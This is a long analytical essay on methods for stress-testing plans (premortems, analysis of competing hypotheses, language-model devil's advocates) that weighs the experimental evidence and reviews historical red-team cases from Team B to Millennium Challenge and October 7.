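1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep quiet about.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one new reason, and they keep going round until the team has recorded them all.
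5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In an ordinary review, anyone who says what might go wrong is casting doubt on the plan. In a premortem, the leader has already said that the plan failed, so a person who can't suggest a reason looks unhelpful. During one such exercise at a very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired, a reason that would be awkward to raise in most meetings.

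Klein has the project manager speak first, while the US Army's red-team school suggested starting with the most junior person. The order matters less here because people have already written their lists, but a nervous junior person could still read out a milder reason.

His best example involves software for military planners. A man who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a faster version that they had been reluctant to mention. As in the hidden-profile experiments, people in the room already had the facts and needed a reason to share them. But this is the inventor's own account of a success, and someone might have raised the problem later anyway.

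### The 30 per cent claim

Advocates of premortems often say the technique makes people 30 per cent better at foreseeing problems. The figure comes from 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

According to *The premortem*, a chapter of an online textbook, people in a 1989 study gave about 30 per cent more reasons when they imagined that an event had definitely happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

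A team that would have listed ten reasons for failure might list thirteen with a premortem. The extra three could include the flaw that would have made the project fail, or all three could be far-fetched. The increase in number may also depend on which method the premortem is compared with. When 72 people reviewed their own group's plan for an engineering task, those who used a premortem did not produce significantly more reasons than those who imagined a worst case. When 82 people reviewed a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem did produce more.

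### Confidence in the plan

Klein later helped test whether a premortem makes people less sure of a plan. He, Elizabeth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic, according to ISCRAM's *Proceedings Book of Abstracts* for a 2010 conference on crisis management. Some did a premortem, while others critiqued the plan, listed its pros and cons, or listed only its cons. A baseline group used none of these methods.

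Both kinds of list reduced confidence more than the baseline did. The premortem reduced it most, by about twice as much as either list. After people had thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. If plans of a certain kind succeed 80 per cent of the time, a planner who gives one a 90 per cent chance is overconfident, but a premortem that lowers the estimate to 70 per cent leaves it just as far off. Veinott and her colleagues measured how people felt about the flu plan, not its real chances, so they could not tell whether the drop in confidence was a correction or an overcorrection. The later rise in confidence is just as hard to judge, because it was justified only if the solutions were good.

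Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found the same effect again with a different plan in *Premortem* (2020). They asked 53 students to evaluate a plan that required them to change their email passwords after a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The difference was large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 43 students, premortems done alone and in groups had similar effects on confidence, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest difference. The researchers also concluded that premortems lead to better ideas, but they reported only ratings of confidence and understanding.

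*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a much larger set of experiments by a different team, with 2,345 people across three studies and a pilot. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But they also led people to blame more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and did not make them more likely to do anything to improve their results.

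These were individuals thinking about their own performance, and luck decides a lot of basketball games. A team reviewing a plan can change more. But the last step of Klein's procedure, in which the manager looks for improvements, is easy to skip after an enjoyable meeting. Writing beside each reason what the team could do about it and who will do it would help.

### Whether premortems find real problems

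The strongest evidence for the premortem comes from an experiment that did assess quality. *The premortem* describes how Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. All the teams received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. They had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

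Senior faculty members then scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as high quality only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. Premortem teams found significantly more of these risks and proposed more effective changes.

The researchers had based the plan on a real project in which serious problems had surprised the people running it, so they could check whether each team had predicted what actually went wrong. The premortem teams predicted it better. This is much closer to measuring whether people "correctly identify" problems than anything in the 1989 study, but it came nine years after Klein used the phrase. The study tested only one plan, with at most about 25 teams.

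There is also a little evidence that premortems improve performance. In an experiment with 52 Army cadets, teams planned and carried out six timed field exercises, half using a premortem and half using the standard military review. The premortem teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate, without taking longer to plan. These results may not apply to strategy, since a field exercise lasts minutes or hours and a strategy can take years to fail.

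### A matrix of evidence and hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a method for judging what is happening or what will happen, so a red team would use it more on the beliefs behind a plan than on the plan itself. Richards Heuer developed it to stop American intelligence analysts from settling on one explanation and then collecting evidence for it. It is one of the structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures that intelligence agencies teach to reduce errors of judgement. The original text, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

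An analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, rating how well the evidence fits each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst can remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, because it doesn't help in choosing between them. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

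Suppose the department in the heating-grant example finds that applications have fallen by a third since the paper form closed.

| Evidence | Applicants can't use the website | They are waiting for cold weather | Fewer people qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the helpline have doubled | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| The fall is largest among people over 80 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Applications held up where libraries offer help | 2 | −1 | −2 |
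| 91 per cent of last year's applicants can use the internet | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **−3** |

The winning hypothesis is that people are waiting for cold weather, although none of the evidence supports it. Most of us would instead go by the first column and fix the website.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, criticize this scoring rule with a similar example. They suspect that it comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but a single conflicting fact seldom refutes a claim about one situation, such as "applicants can't use the website". They also object that the method does not clearly define "consistent" or prompt analysts to consider how likely each hypothesis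 was before the evidence came in.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and his colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged a little over a year's experience. Half took a half-day course in ACH and then applied the method to a problem. The other half worked on the same problem in any way they liked and took the course afterwards.

The problem was to judge which of four imaginary tribes a captured man belonged to. Acanda made up 5 per cent of the population, Bango 20 per cent, Conda 30 per cent and Dengo 45 per cent. The analysts also had twelve clues about the man and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. This meant there was a correct answer, from Bayes' theorem:

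probability of a tribe ∝ its share of the population × P(clue 1 | tribe) × P(clue 2 | tribe) × …

P(clue 1 | tribe) is the proportion of that tribe who fit the first clue, and the formula assumes that the clues are independent within each tribe. One clue is that the man was under 40, which is true of 90 per cent of the Conda and Dengo but only 10 per cent of the Acanda and Bango. That clue alone raises the probability that he is Dengo from 45 to 58 per cent. With all twelve clues, he is most likely to be Conda, at 46 per cent, followed by Dengo at 31, Bango at 15 and Acanda at 8.

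An analyst who left out the population shares but did everything else perfectly would judge Acanda the most likely, at 36 per cent, when it is the least likely. ACH has no step for including the shares. An analyst could add a row for them, but it would count for no more than any other row.

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the analysts' written work. Some totals are below 25 because the researchers could not assess every answer.

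| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the clues told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Were consistent in their final conclusion | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The trained analysts were more thorough than the untrained ones but about as likely to be wrong. Their extra care with the clues may have distracted them from the population shares, which more than half of the untrained analysts used without prompting. Mandel and his colleagues examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave and found that the trained group was better at judging which clues were useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were more consistent with one another and slightly more accurate.

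The trained analysts' results may not be a fair test of ACH as written, because they did not really use the method. Only five of them based their conclusions solely on the inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently throughout. In a separate experiment on criminal evidence, *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants also seem to have misapplied the method. An organization that adopted ACH could well have the same problem, since its staff would probably have no more training than these analysts did.

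The test also did not measure whether ACH helps people think of explanations, which it might do well. The analysts already knew that there were four tribes, whereas people reviewing a plan may not have thought of the right explanation. Making them write down several could be useful even if they then ignored the scores.

Simple arithmetic on the analysts' answers did help. Many gave probabilities that did not add up to 100 per cent. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures so that they did, and then combined the figures from different analysts, the average error fell by 61 per cent. A red team can do much the same by averaging its members' private estimates of the chance that a plan will succeed. Averaging won't help if everyone shares a mistaken belief.

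### What reviews of the techniques concluded

The 2018 and 2019 papers come from one experiment with 50 people, so they count as one failure, not two. The earlier tests were smaller. Dhami and colleagues describe one with 24 people. ACH reduced the tendency to favour an initial hypothesis among those with no experience of analysis, but not among those with experience, who were less biased to begin with. Another test used nine groups of three students, all of whom used ACH, so it could not show whether ACH helped. Groups whose members started with different beliefs were less biased than groups who agreed, which fits the experiments on sincere dissent.

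In a 2016 report for RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that American intelligence agencies had not systematically evaluated structured analytic techniques. In their own pilot comparison, intelligence publications that used the techniques tended to consider a broader range of outcomes. But analysts may have used the techniques mainly when they had more time, which could explain the difference.

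Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of twelve techniques was more favourable, concluding that ACH was effective and had a "highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call this conclusion unwarranted. Judging by the studies they describe, they are right, because tests on a few dozen students and engineers, often with no suitable comparison group, are not highly credible evidence.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued more broadly in 2018 that the techniques are used to reduce one bias with no check on whether they cause the opposite one. For example, a technique meant to reduce overconfidence could leave people underconfident. They also doubted that breaking a problem into many small ratings makes judgement more reliable, since each rating is another chance for error. Mandel also worked on the 50-analyst experiment, so this review does not independently confirm its results. The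 point about opposite biases also applies to the premortem, because most tests of it have measured only whether confidence goes down.

### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model can write a critique in seconds, without the career risk a human critic may face. In an early experiment, reported in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues gave groups recommendations from an AI system and added a language model as devil's advocate. The model argued against the recommendation in some groups and against the majority's opinion in others. Only some versions could reply to the group.

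The researchers found signs that a model arguing against the AI system's recommendation could make groups better at accepting the system's advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Participants thought more highly of the versions that could reply. But the groups were deciding whether to trust advice, and had no plan of their own to defend. Language models have also improved greatly since then, so the quality of the criticism in this experiment is a poor guide to what a current model could offer.

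In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues tested an AI devil's advocate in 12 groups of mixed rank, each with three senior members and one junior. Each group made decisions with and without the AI critic. People were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when they had it, and the junior members benefited most, but greater satisfaction doesn't show that the groups made better decisions. Schweiger's students were less satisfied when they had to argue with one another, so people may mind an objection less when it doesn't come from a colleague.

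Most such experiments use tasks with verifiable answers, which are convenient for researchers, but a model that can correct a wrong answer to a puzzle may not be able to identify why a five-year strategy will fail. A model also has the weakness Nemeth found in assigned critics, because everyone knows that somebody asked it to object.

### When the planners used the same model

Many planners now use a language model to draft their plans. If they ask for a critique in the same conversation, their reasons for thinking the plan is good are already in the model's input and can influence the critique. Starting a new conversation and giving the model only the plan removes that influence. The model still has the same errors and gaps in its knowledge, however, and these may have affected the draft too.

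Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they came from different developers. The study used test questions rather than critiques of plans, but its results are a good reason not to treat three models' approval of a strategy as three independent opinions.

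A critique from the model that helped write the plan is therefore closer to self-criticism than to an external red team, and organizations should not record it as an independent review. It can still be useful. In the heating-grant example, a model could easily point out that nobody has asked the libraries. A caseworker would already know that callers to the helpline keep getting stuck on the proof-of-income page, but the model would have that information only if someone supplied it. It makes sense for people to write down their own objections before using the model to look for what they missed, so that they don't just adopt its list.

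An organization could test this on its own past plans by giving the original documents to people, a model, or both together, and counting how many of the eventual problems each predicted. The plans would have to be unpublished, because otherwise the model's training data might include what happened.

### What to use on a plan

The premortem has the most support of the three methods. Several experiments show that it reduces confidence, and one good experiment with professionals shows that it can uncover real risks. It takes less than an hour, so it is worth trying even with limited evidence.

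The evidence is against using ACH to make judgements more accurate, at least with the amount of training most people would get. A red team could still list rival explanations without scoring them, though these experiments did not test that. AI critics have shown some promise on small decisions, but none of the experiments tested them on an organization's strategy.

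## Case reports of red teams and red cells

Unlike the volunteers in the experiments, the people the best-known red teams and red cells worked for had budgets, careers and troops at stake. The useful questions about each case are who commissioned the review, how independent the reviewers were, what they said, what the decision-maker did and whether later evidence supported the reviewers' findings.

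### The devil's advocate the CIA never appointed

On Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and surprised both Israeli and American intelligence. In a bulletin dated the same day, the CIA judged that a military initiative made "little sense" for Egypt. Three weeks later William Colby, the new Director of Central Intelligence, told Henry Kissinger that analysts needed some "automatic challenge" to their consensus.

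*Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) uses declassified memos to trace what happened to the idea of devil's advocacy. General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, tested it in January 1974 by having a staff member play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. He also suggested attaching a dissent, clearly labelled as artificial, to estimates that passed unanimously year after year.

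Colby's staff then spent most of 1974 on a proposal, based mainly on interviews with the managers who produced intelligence reports. Most of these managers opposed a formal devil's advocate. They said analysts could better settle disagreements among themselves while drafting, and many papers had very tight deadlines. Some argued that playing the role drives a person towards extreme positions, because everyone knows it is a role. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second opinion that the agencies had no reason to think correct.

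These objections are reasonable, and Nemeth's experiments later gave some support to the one about role-playing. But the staff had mostly consulted the people whose work the advocate would criticize. The staff recognized this problem, noting that the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have a real impact.

In a February 1975 memo, General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, offered Colby a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only when a paper was unusually important, contained clearly controversial judgements, or would probably do serious harm if it was wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the memo. An organization that can't review everything could use the same filter. The test of harm is the most useful of the three criteria, because a mistake everyone shares will not look controversial.

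### Team B

The next challenge came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. The board distrusted the agencies' joint estimates of Soviet nuclear forces and asked for a competing analysis in August 1975. Colby put it off. According to the Wikipedia article *Team B*, he doubted that an ad hoc group could produce a more thorough assessment than the agencies. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the competing analysis in 1976.

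Bush and a committee of the board chose three outside panels, on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The panels used the same secret data as the agencies' analysts, who formed the A teams. The first two worked constructively with the analysts and attracted no publicity. "Team B" usually refers to the third panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz among those present, along with Daniel Graham, who had promoted the devil's advocate two years earlier. Pipes also hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a veteran official and prominent hawk. The team was independent of the analysts it reviewed, but the organizers had picked its members for their darker view of the Soviet Union.

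The team's report, released as the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), argued that the Soviet Union wanted military superiority and that the agencies had missed this. In the team's view, analysts counted weapons without asking what Soviet leaders wanted them for, and assumed that those leaders thought like Americans. The team also argued that analysts examined each weapons programme separately, so they could overlook the programmes' combined significance.

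The team was sometimes more confident than its evidence justified. It found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway. The lack of evidence should have made such a system seem at least slightly less likely, because no observation could count against a theory that is supported whether or not the weapon is found.

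The report soon leaked, angering Bush and giving opponents of détente new material. By February 1977, an intelligence official had asked for an independent assessment of the team's criticisms, according to the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). A later article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Team B*, examined whether the outside experts had contributed to the American military build-up of the 1980s. Their influence is hard to establish because many other people also wanted a build-up.

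Later evidence contradicted the team's estimates. The team described the Soviet economy as large and expanding when growth was slowing. It also expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the scholar Anne Hessing Cahn later put the actual number at 235. Raymond Garthoff, a historian of Soviet policy quoted in the Wikipedia article, concluded that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms... proved to be wrong".

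Team B's defenders still have a case. The agencies had underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the late 1960s, so it was reasonable to suspect they were underestimating Soviet forces again. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the habits Team B identified, such as viewing each weapons programme in isolation, still weaken American assessments. Team B's criticism that analysts assume the enemy thinks like them could also be right even though its estimate of the number of bombers was wrong.

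The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1978 report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, probably gives the fairest verdict. The committee considered outside review legitimate and found some of the criticisms valid, especially on technical questions. But the organizers had filled the panel on Soviet objectives from only one segment of opinion, which made its contribution less valuable. The committee declined to judge whose estimates were correct.

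Bush could have added another panel that thought the agencies too pessimistic. The only outsiders were hawks, so the exercise became a fight between them and the agencies' own analysts. Richards Heuer, who developed analysis of competing hypotheses, remembered it as "predictable failure and entrenched warfare". The two less contentious panels had narrower questions, such as how accurately a missile could land, which are easier to settle with data.

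### Israel's devil's advocate unit

After a commission of inquiry investigated the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a unit in 1974 to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches, according to Al Majalla. Israelis usually call the unit Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is true".

Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of military intelligence's research division, described the unit's methods in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution, *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*. The unit wrote papers opposing the analysts' conclusions, and others about sudden changes for the worse that nobody expected. It sent its memos directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. Kuperwasser thought the unit worked because its officers were experienced and the analysts respected them.

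Bar (2024), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, reports in *7 October* that military intelligence later reduced the number of officers in the unit and the rank of its commander, and that the unit had "lost its relevance" by October 2023. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* also describes a team that had shrunk to a handful of people.

Four times in the weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023, the head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he sent papers on 21 and 26 September and made the same argument at an annual assessment meeting on the 26th and in a debate before the head of military intelligence the next day. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because Israel was moving towards normal relations with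 Saudi Arabia and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering.

This account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack, when he had an obvious interest in showing that he had warned people. But he gave dates and said the papers had gone to all the military and political decision-makers, so others could easily contradict him if the account were untrue.

He was right to question whether Israel had deterred Hamas and to warn that violence was close, but he was less specific about what form it would take. A "confrontation" might have meant rockets, which Israel had dealt with many times. According to The Jerusalem Post, intelligence sources discussing the army's investigations said that the main failure, at every level, was not considering that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion.

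A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had given a more specific warning, telling several officers that Hamas had a clear plan to attack. Fabian reports in *Gaza Division intel officer on October 7 formally dismissed from the IDF* that the unit had also issued a dossier on 19 September about Hamas training for a large-scale invasion. The intelligence officer responsible for Gaza called her warnings "completely imaginary". The army dismissed him in September 2026. On 4 October, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave the non-commissioned officer a certificate for her "intellectual courage", according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026).

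Within three weeks, the army heard from both an official devil's advocate and a sincere dissenter with detailed evidence, and neither got it to prepare for an invasion. The experiments suggest that sincere dissent generally works better, but their participants had to sit through the discussion, whereas an officer can ignore an email. Bar reports that superiors of an expert who had translated Hamas's plan agreed on 28 September to discuss her findings "after the holidays", but Hamas attacked before they met.

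A team of outside experts reviewed 25 of the Israeli army's internal investigations into October 7 and rejected five, including the one on the mistaken belief about Hamas, according to JNS's *IDF chief takes first step toward holding brass accountable for Oct. 7*. TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* reports that the experts found various units already had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" but the army had not acted on it.

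In November 2025 Zamir appointed Roni Numa, a retired general, to investigate how Hamas's attack plans had been handled, a subject the first investigations had left out, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack*. The panel was still working in July 2026, when Al-Araby Al-Jadeed (2026) reported its preliminary findings. It had found that intelligence about a plan to break through the border defences had been arriving since 2016 or 2017, and that the belief that Hamas was too frightened to carry it out had persisted under three chiefs of staff. Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* quotes Numa telling an audience that month, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas."

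The unit's failure has two plausible explanations, which suggest different remedies. If the army ignored it because it had become small and junior, more staff and a higher-ranking commander should help. But *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) attributes much of the surprise to the worldviews and priorities of civilian leaders, which determine whether they take up a warning, discount it or ignore it. A higher-ranking devil's advocate would not have changed the situation Bar describes, in which the government's policy depended on Hamas staying quiet and the cabinet heard from the head of military intelligence only once before the attack.

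The people who ignored the unit had some reason to, because its job was to disagree. If the main assessment is right 95 times in 100 and the unit opposes it every time, the unit will be wrong 95 times, and commanders will learn to expect it to be wrong. George Carver, a senior CIA official, made a similar objection to Colby's plan, writing that it was "rash" to assume that majorities are invariably wrong.

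Israel had thinned out its forces on the Gaza border for the holiday. Even a commander who gave the unit only a one-in-ten chance of being right could have kept more of those troops in place for another two weeks. Asking which precautions would be easy to take is often more useful than asking whether the devil's advocate has won the argument.

### The CIA Red Cell

The CIA set up its own permanent group of challengers only after another surprise, the attacks of 11 September 2001. George Tenet, then its director, created the Red Cell within days. The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* gives the date as 13 September and says he wanted people who would take their analysis "to a whole new zip code". Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* gives it as 12 September and describes a small group, mostly analysts from inside the agency. They began with terrorist threats and later covered most regions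 and subjects.

Despite its name, the group mainly writes alternative analysis instead of playing an adversary. In Marchio's words, Tenet asked for memos and reports that would "provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment". In a February 2010 memo, later published by WikiLeaks, the group considered what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The group suggested that other governments might become less willing to help with secret detentions. This analysis didn't require anyone to play a foreign government, and the memo didn't review a particular plan.

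A memo like this is easy for colleagues to accept because it doesn't claim that they are wrong. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether it did any good, since a reader can find it interesting and change nothing. Much of the group's work is also secret, so outsiders can't count how often it anticipated something that others missed. The Red Cell already existed when American intelligence wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had banned weapons. In 2004 Congress gave the new Director of National Intelligence a duty to ensure alternative analysis, which the law described as commonly called "red team analysis".

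Robert Ovelmen, who became co-chief of the Red Cell just after the 2001 attacks, wrote *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) with two others. The article draws lessons from the group's work and argues that the country faces another period of deep uncertainty and can no longer wait passively for surprises. Ovelmen knows that work firsthand, but he ran the group for years and is hardly a neutral judge. The group has at least lasted a long time, unlike the US Army's red-team school. Leaders may have kept it because it was valuable, or because a few analysts writing optional memos cost little and threatened nobody.

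### How a red cell plays

A red cell in the usual sense works through action, reaction and counteraction. Blue, the side whose plan is being tested, makes a move, Red responds as the adversary would, and Blue has to deal with the response. Suppose Blue destroys the enemy's telephone network, expecting enemy officers to switch to radios that Blue can listen to. Red sends orders by messenger instead. Blue has to find another way to learn what Red intends, and may discover that the rest of its plan depended on listening in.

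Somebody also has to decide what each move achieves. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes the usual method at the US Naval War College. Players write orders for their forces, and adjudicators carry them out as competent junior commanders would. Experts then determine the results of any fighting before the next turn. Adjudicators can make a bad plan succeed in the game by being generous to Blue.

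### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge was an American war game that tested whether better sensors and communications would let US forces win quickly. The US Joint Forces Command ran it in the summer of 2002. It cost about $250 million and had more than 13,500 participants, some of them troops in the field. The Blue team represented US forces, and the Red team represented a hostile country on the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. He was more independent than most officers would have been because he no longer depended on the services for promotion. William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told reporters beforehand that Red could win.

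Focal Points' *Beware the Millennium Challenge War Game*, a newsletter article sympathetic to Van Riper, describes what happened next. He kept his forces off the radio and passed messages by old-fashioned means. When Blue's carrier group entered the Gulf, Red fired cruise missiles from land, commercial ships and civilian aircraft, and sent in swarms of speedboats full of explosives. Within minutes, Red had sunk between sixteen and nineteen warships and killed an estimated 20,000 sailors in the simulation.

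The organizers suspended the game, restored Blue's fleet and started again. In the second run, they banned some of Red's weapons and tactics and sometimes revealed Red's positions to Blue, and Blue won. Van Riper gave up his command in protest partway through and said that the organizers had rigged the game to confirm ideas they already held.

Senior officers defended the restart. Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that if Blue had stayed out of the exercise after the first day, everyone would have wasted the remaining thirteen. He was right about that, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise their part, and the restart let the organizers learn about things other than missile defence.

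But that doesn't justify the limits on Red afterwards. Blue could have started again with a new fleet against the same free opponent, and the organizers would have learned whether Blue could adapt. Martin Mayer, Kernan's deputy, denied that anyone had "cooked" the books. Yet the command conceded in its final report that the organizers had constrained Red's play until "the end state was scripted", which supports the main part of Van Riper's complaint.

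The first attack is weaker evidence about a real war than its fame suggests. A simulation determined how many missiles got through, and different assumptions about the ships' defences would have changed the number of ships sunk. Van Riper had exposed a possibility that the planners needed to examine, which they could have done by replaying the attack with different assumptions. Focal Points recalled the game in April 2026, when American destroyers entered the Gulf during a ceasefire with Iran, and treated it as a warning to the president. The game is a good reason to take speedboats and cheap missiles seriously, but it can't be used to predict how many ships the navy would lose.

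### The US Navy's current practice

The US Navy has since tried a more systematic approach. The Office of Naval Intelligence's *ONI Red Wargaming Bench*, published in July 2026, describes a small team that designs war games for intelligence analysts and prepares the analysts to play Red in the Navy's larger games. Tim Smith, a member of the team, says it will "vary Red while holding Blue constant".

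As in an experiment, the team keeps the plan the same and changes the enemy. It might play the same American plan against an enemy that strikes first, one that blockades a port and waits, and one that runs short of fuel. If the plan fails only against the blockade, the planners know which weakness to fix. In Millennium Challenge, Blue first faced a free opponent and then a restricted one, so its later victory was little evidence that it had learned anything.

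Holding Blue constant also has a drawback. If Blue's decisions are fixed as well as its forces, Blue can't adapt, and the game loses the counteraction. The Office of Naval Intelligence wants its players to be analysts who know its existing assessments and can deepen or challenge them. People who know an enemy well will play it more realistically, but they may also play it exactly as their office already expects. Including an outsider in Red, as the UK Ministry of Defence recommends for red teams, would reduce that risk.

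The Navy's announcement opens with Admiral Chester Nimitz's recollection, after the war was won, that pre-war games had been so thorough that nothing in the Pacific war was "strange or unexpected". Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, however, had surprised the fleet.

Larger games have their own problems. Compton and colleagues describe Global 21, which brought more than 700 participants to the Naval War College for nine 20-hour days. Detailed computer simulations helped determine the results but did not fit well with turn-based play. The organizers also used AI tools to look for important findings, which they kept separate from the human analysts' findings and later compared with them. The tools had difficulty identifying which individual decisions mattered. A few people and a careful umpire are usually enough to test a strategy on paper.

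### The bin Laden estimates

In the spring of 2011, CIA analysts believed that Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had tracked his suspected courier to the compound but had no photograph of bin Laden or other direct proof that he was there. Barack Obama had to decide whether to send troops into Pakistan without telling its government.

Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, worried that the CIA's analysts had become too attached to their theory that bin Laden was living in the compound. He arranged for a red team of analysts who had not worked on the case to look for other explanations. *Manhunt* (2012), by the journalist Peter Bergen, reports that the red team considered whether the compound might belong to a different al-Qaeda leader, or whether the courier might now be working for someone else. The team found no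 alternative more likely than bin Laden, but put the chance that he was there at only 40 to 60 per cent.

Others were more confident. The CIA's lead analyst put the probability that bin Laden was in the compound at 95 per cent, many of his colleagues put it at about 80, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60. Morell had been through the mistake about Iraq's weapons and thought the circumstantial case there had been stronger. Obama complained that these numbers disguised the uncertainty instead of giving him useful information, and told his advisers the decision was a coin flip. He ordered the raid anyway, and American troops found bin Laden there and killed him.

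Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser think that Obama and his advisers handled the numbers badly. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), they argue that a decision-maker can always condense a range of probabilities into a single figure without losing anything that matters for an immediate decision. Suppose you think it equally likely that the right estimate is 40 per cent or 80 per cent. Then the chance that bin Laden is there is

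(0.5 × 40%) + (0.5 × 80%) = 60%

In a hundred decisions like this, you would expect to find the man you were looking for in about sixty, just as you would if everybody had agreed on 60 per cent from the start.

The combined estimate depends on how much you trust each adviser's judgement, and disagreement between them doesn't by itself make the chance 50 per cent. With equal weights on 95 per cent for the lead analyst, 60 for Morell and 50 for the middle of the red team's range, the average is 68 per cent. If you give the lead analyst half the weight because he knows the case best, it rises to 75. Obama would have had to rely almost entirely on the red team to get down to 50.

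The next step is to compare the figure with the lowest chance at which the raid would be worthwhile. If success would bring a benefit B and raiding the wrong house would do harm C, it makes sense to go ahead when

p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of finding bin Laden is twice the harm of a mistaken raid, the raid is justified when the probability that he is there exceeds 33 per cent. The red team's estimate and all the higher ones are above that threshold, so the advisers could have stopped arguing about the number. If the harm is twice the benefit, the threshold rises to 67 per cent, and the decision depends on whether Morell or the lead analyst is right. A sponsor can save time by working out this threshold before asking a red team for probabilities.

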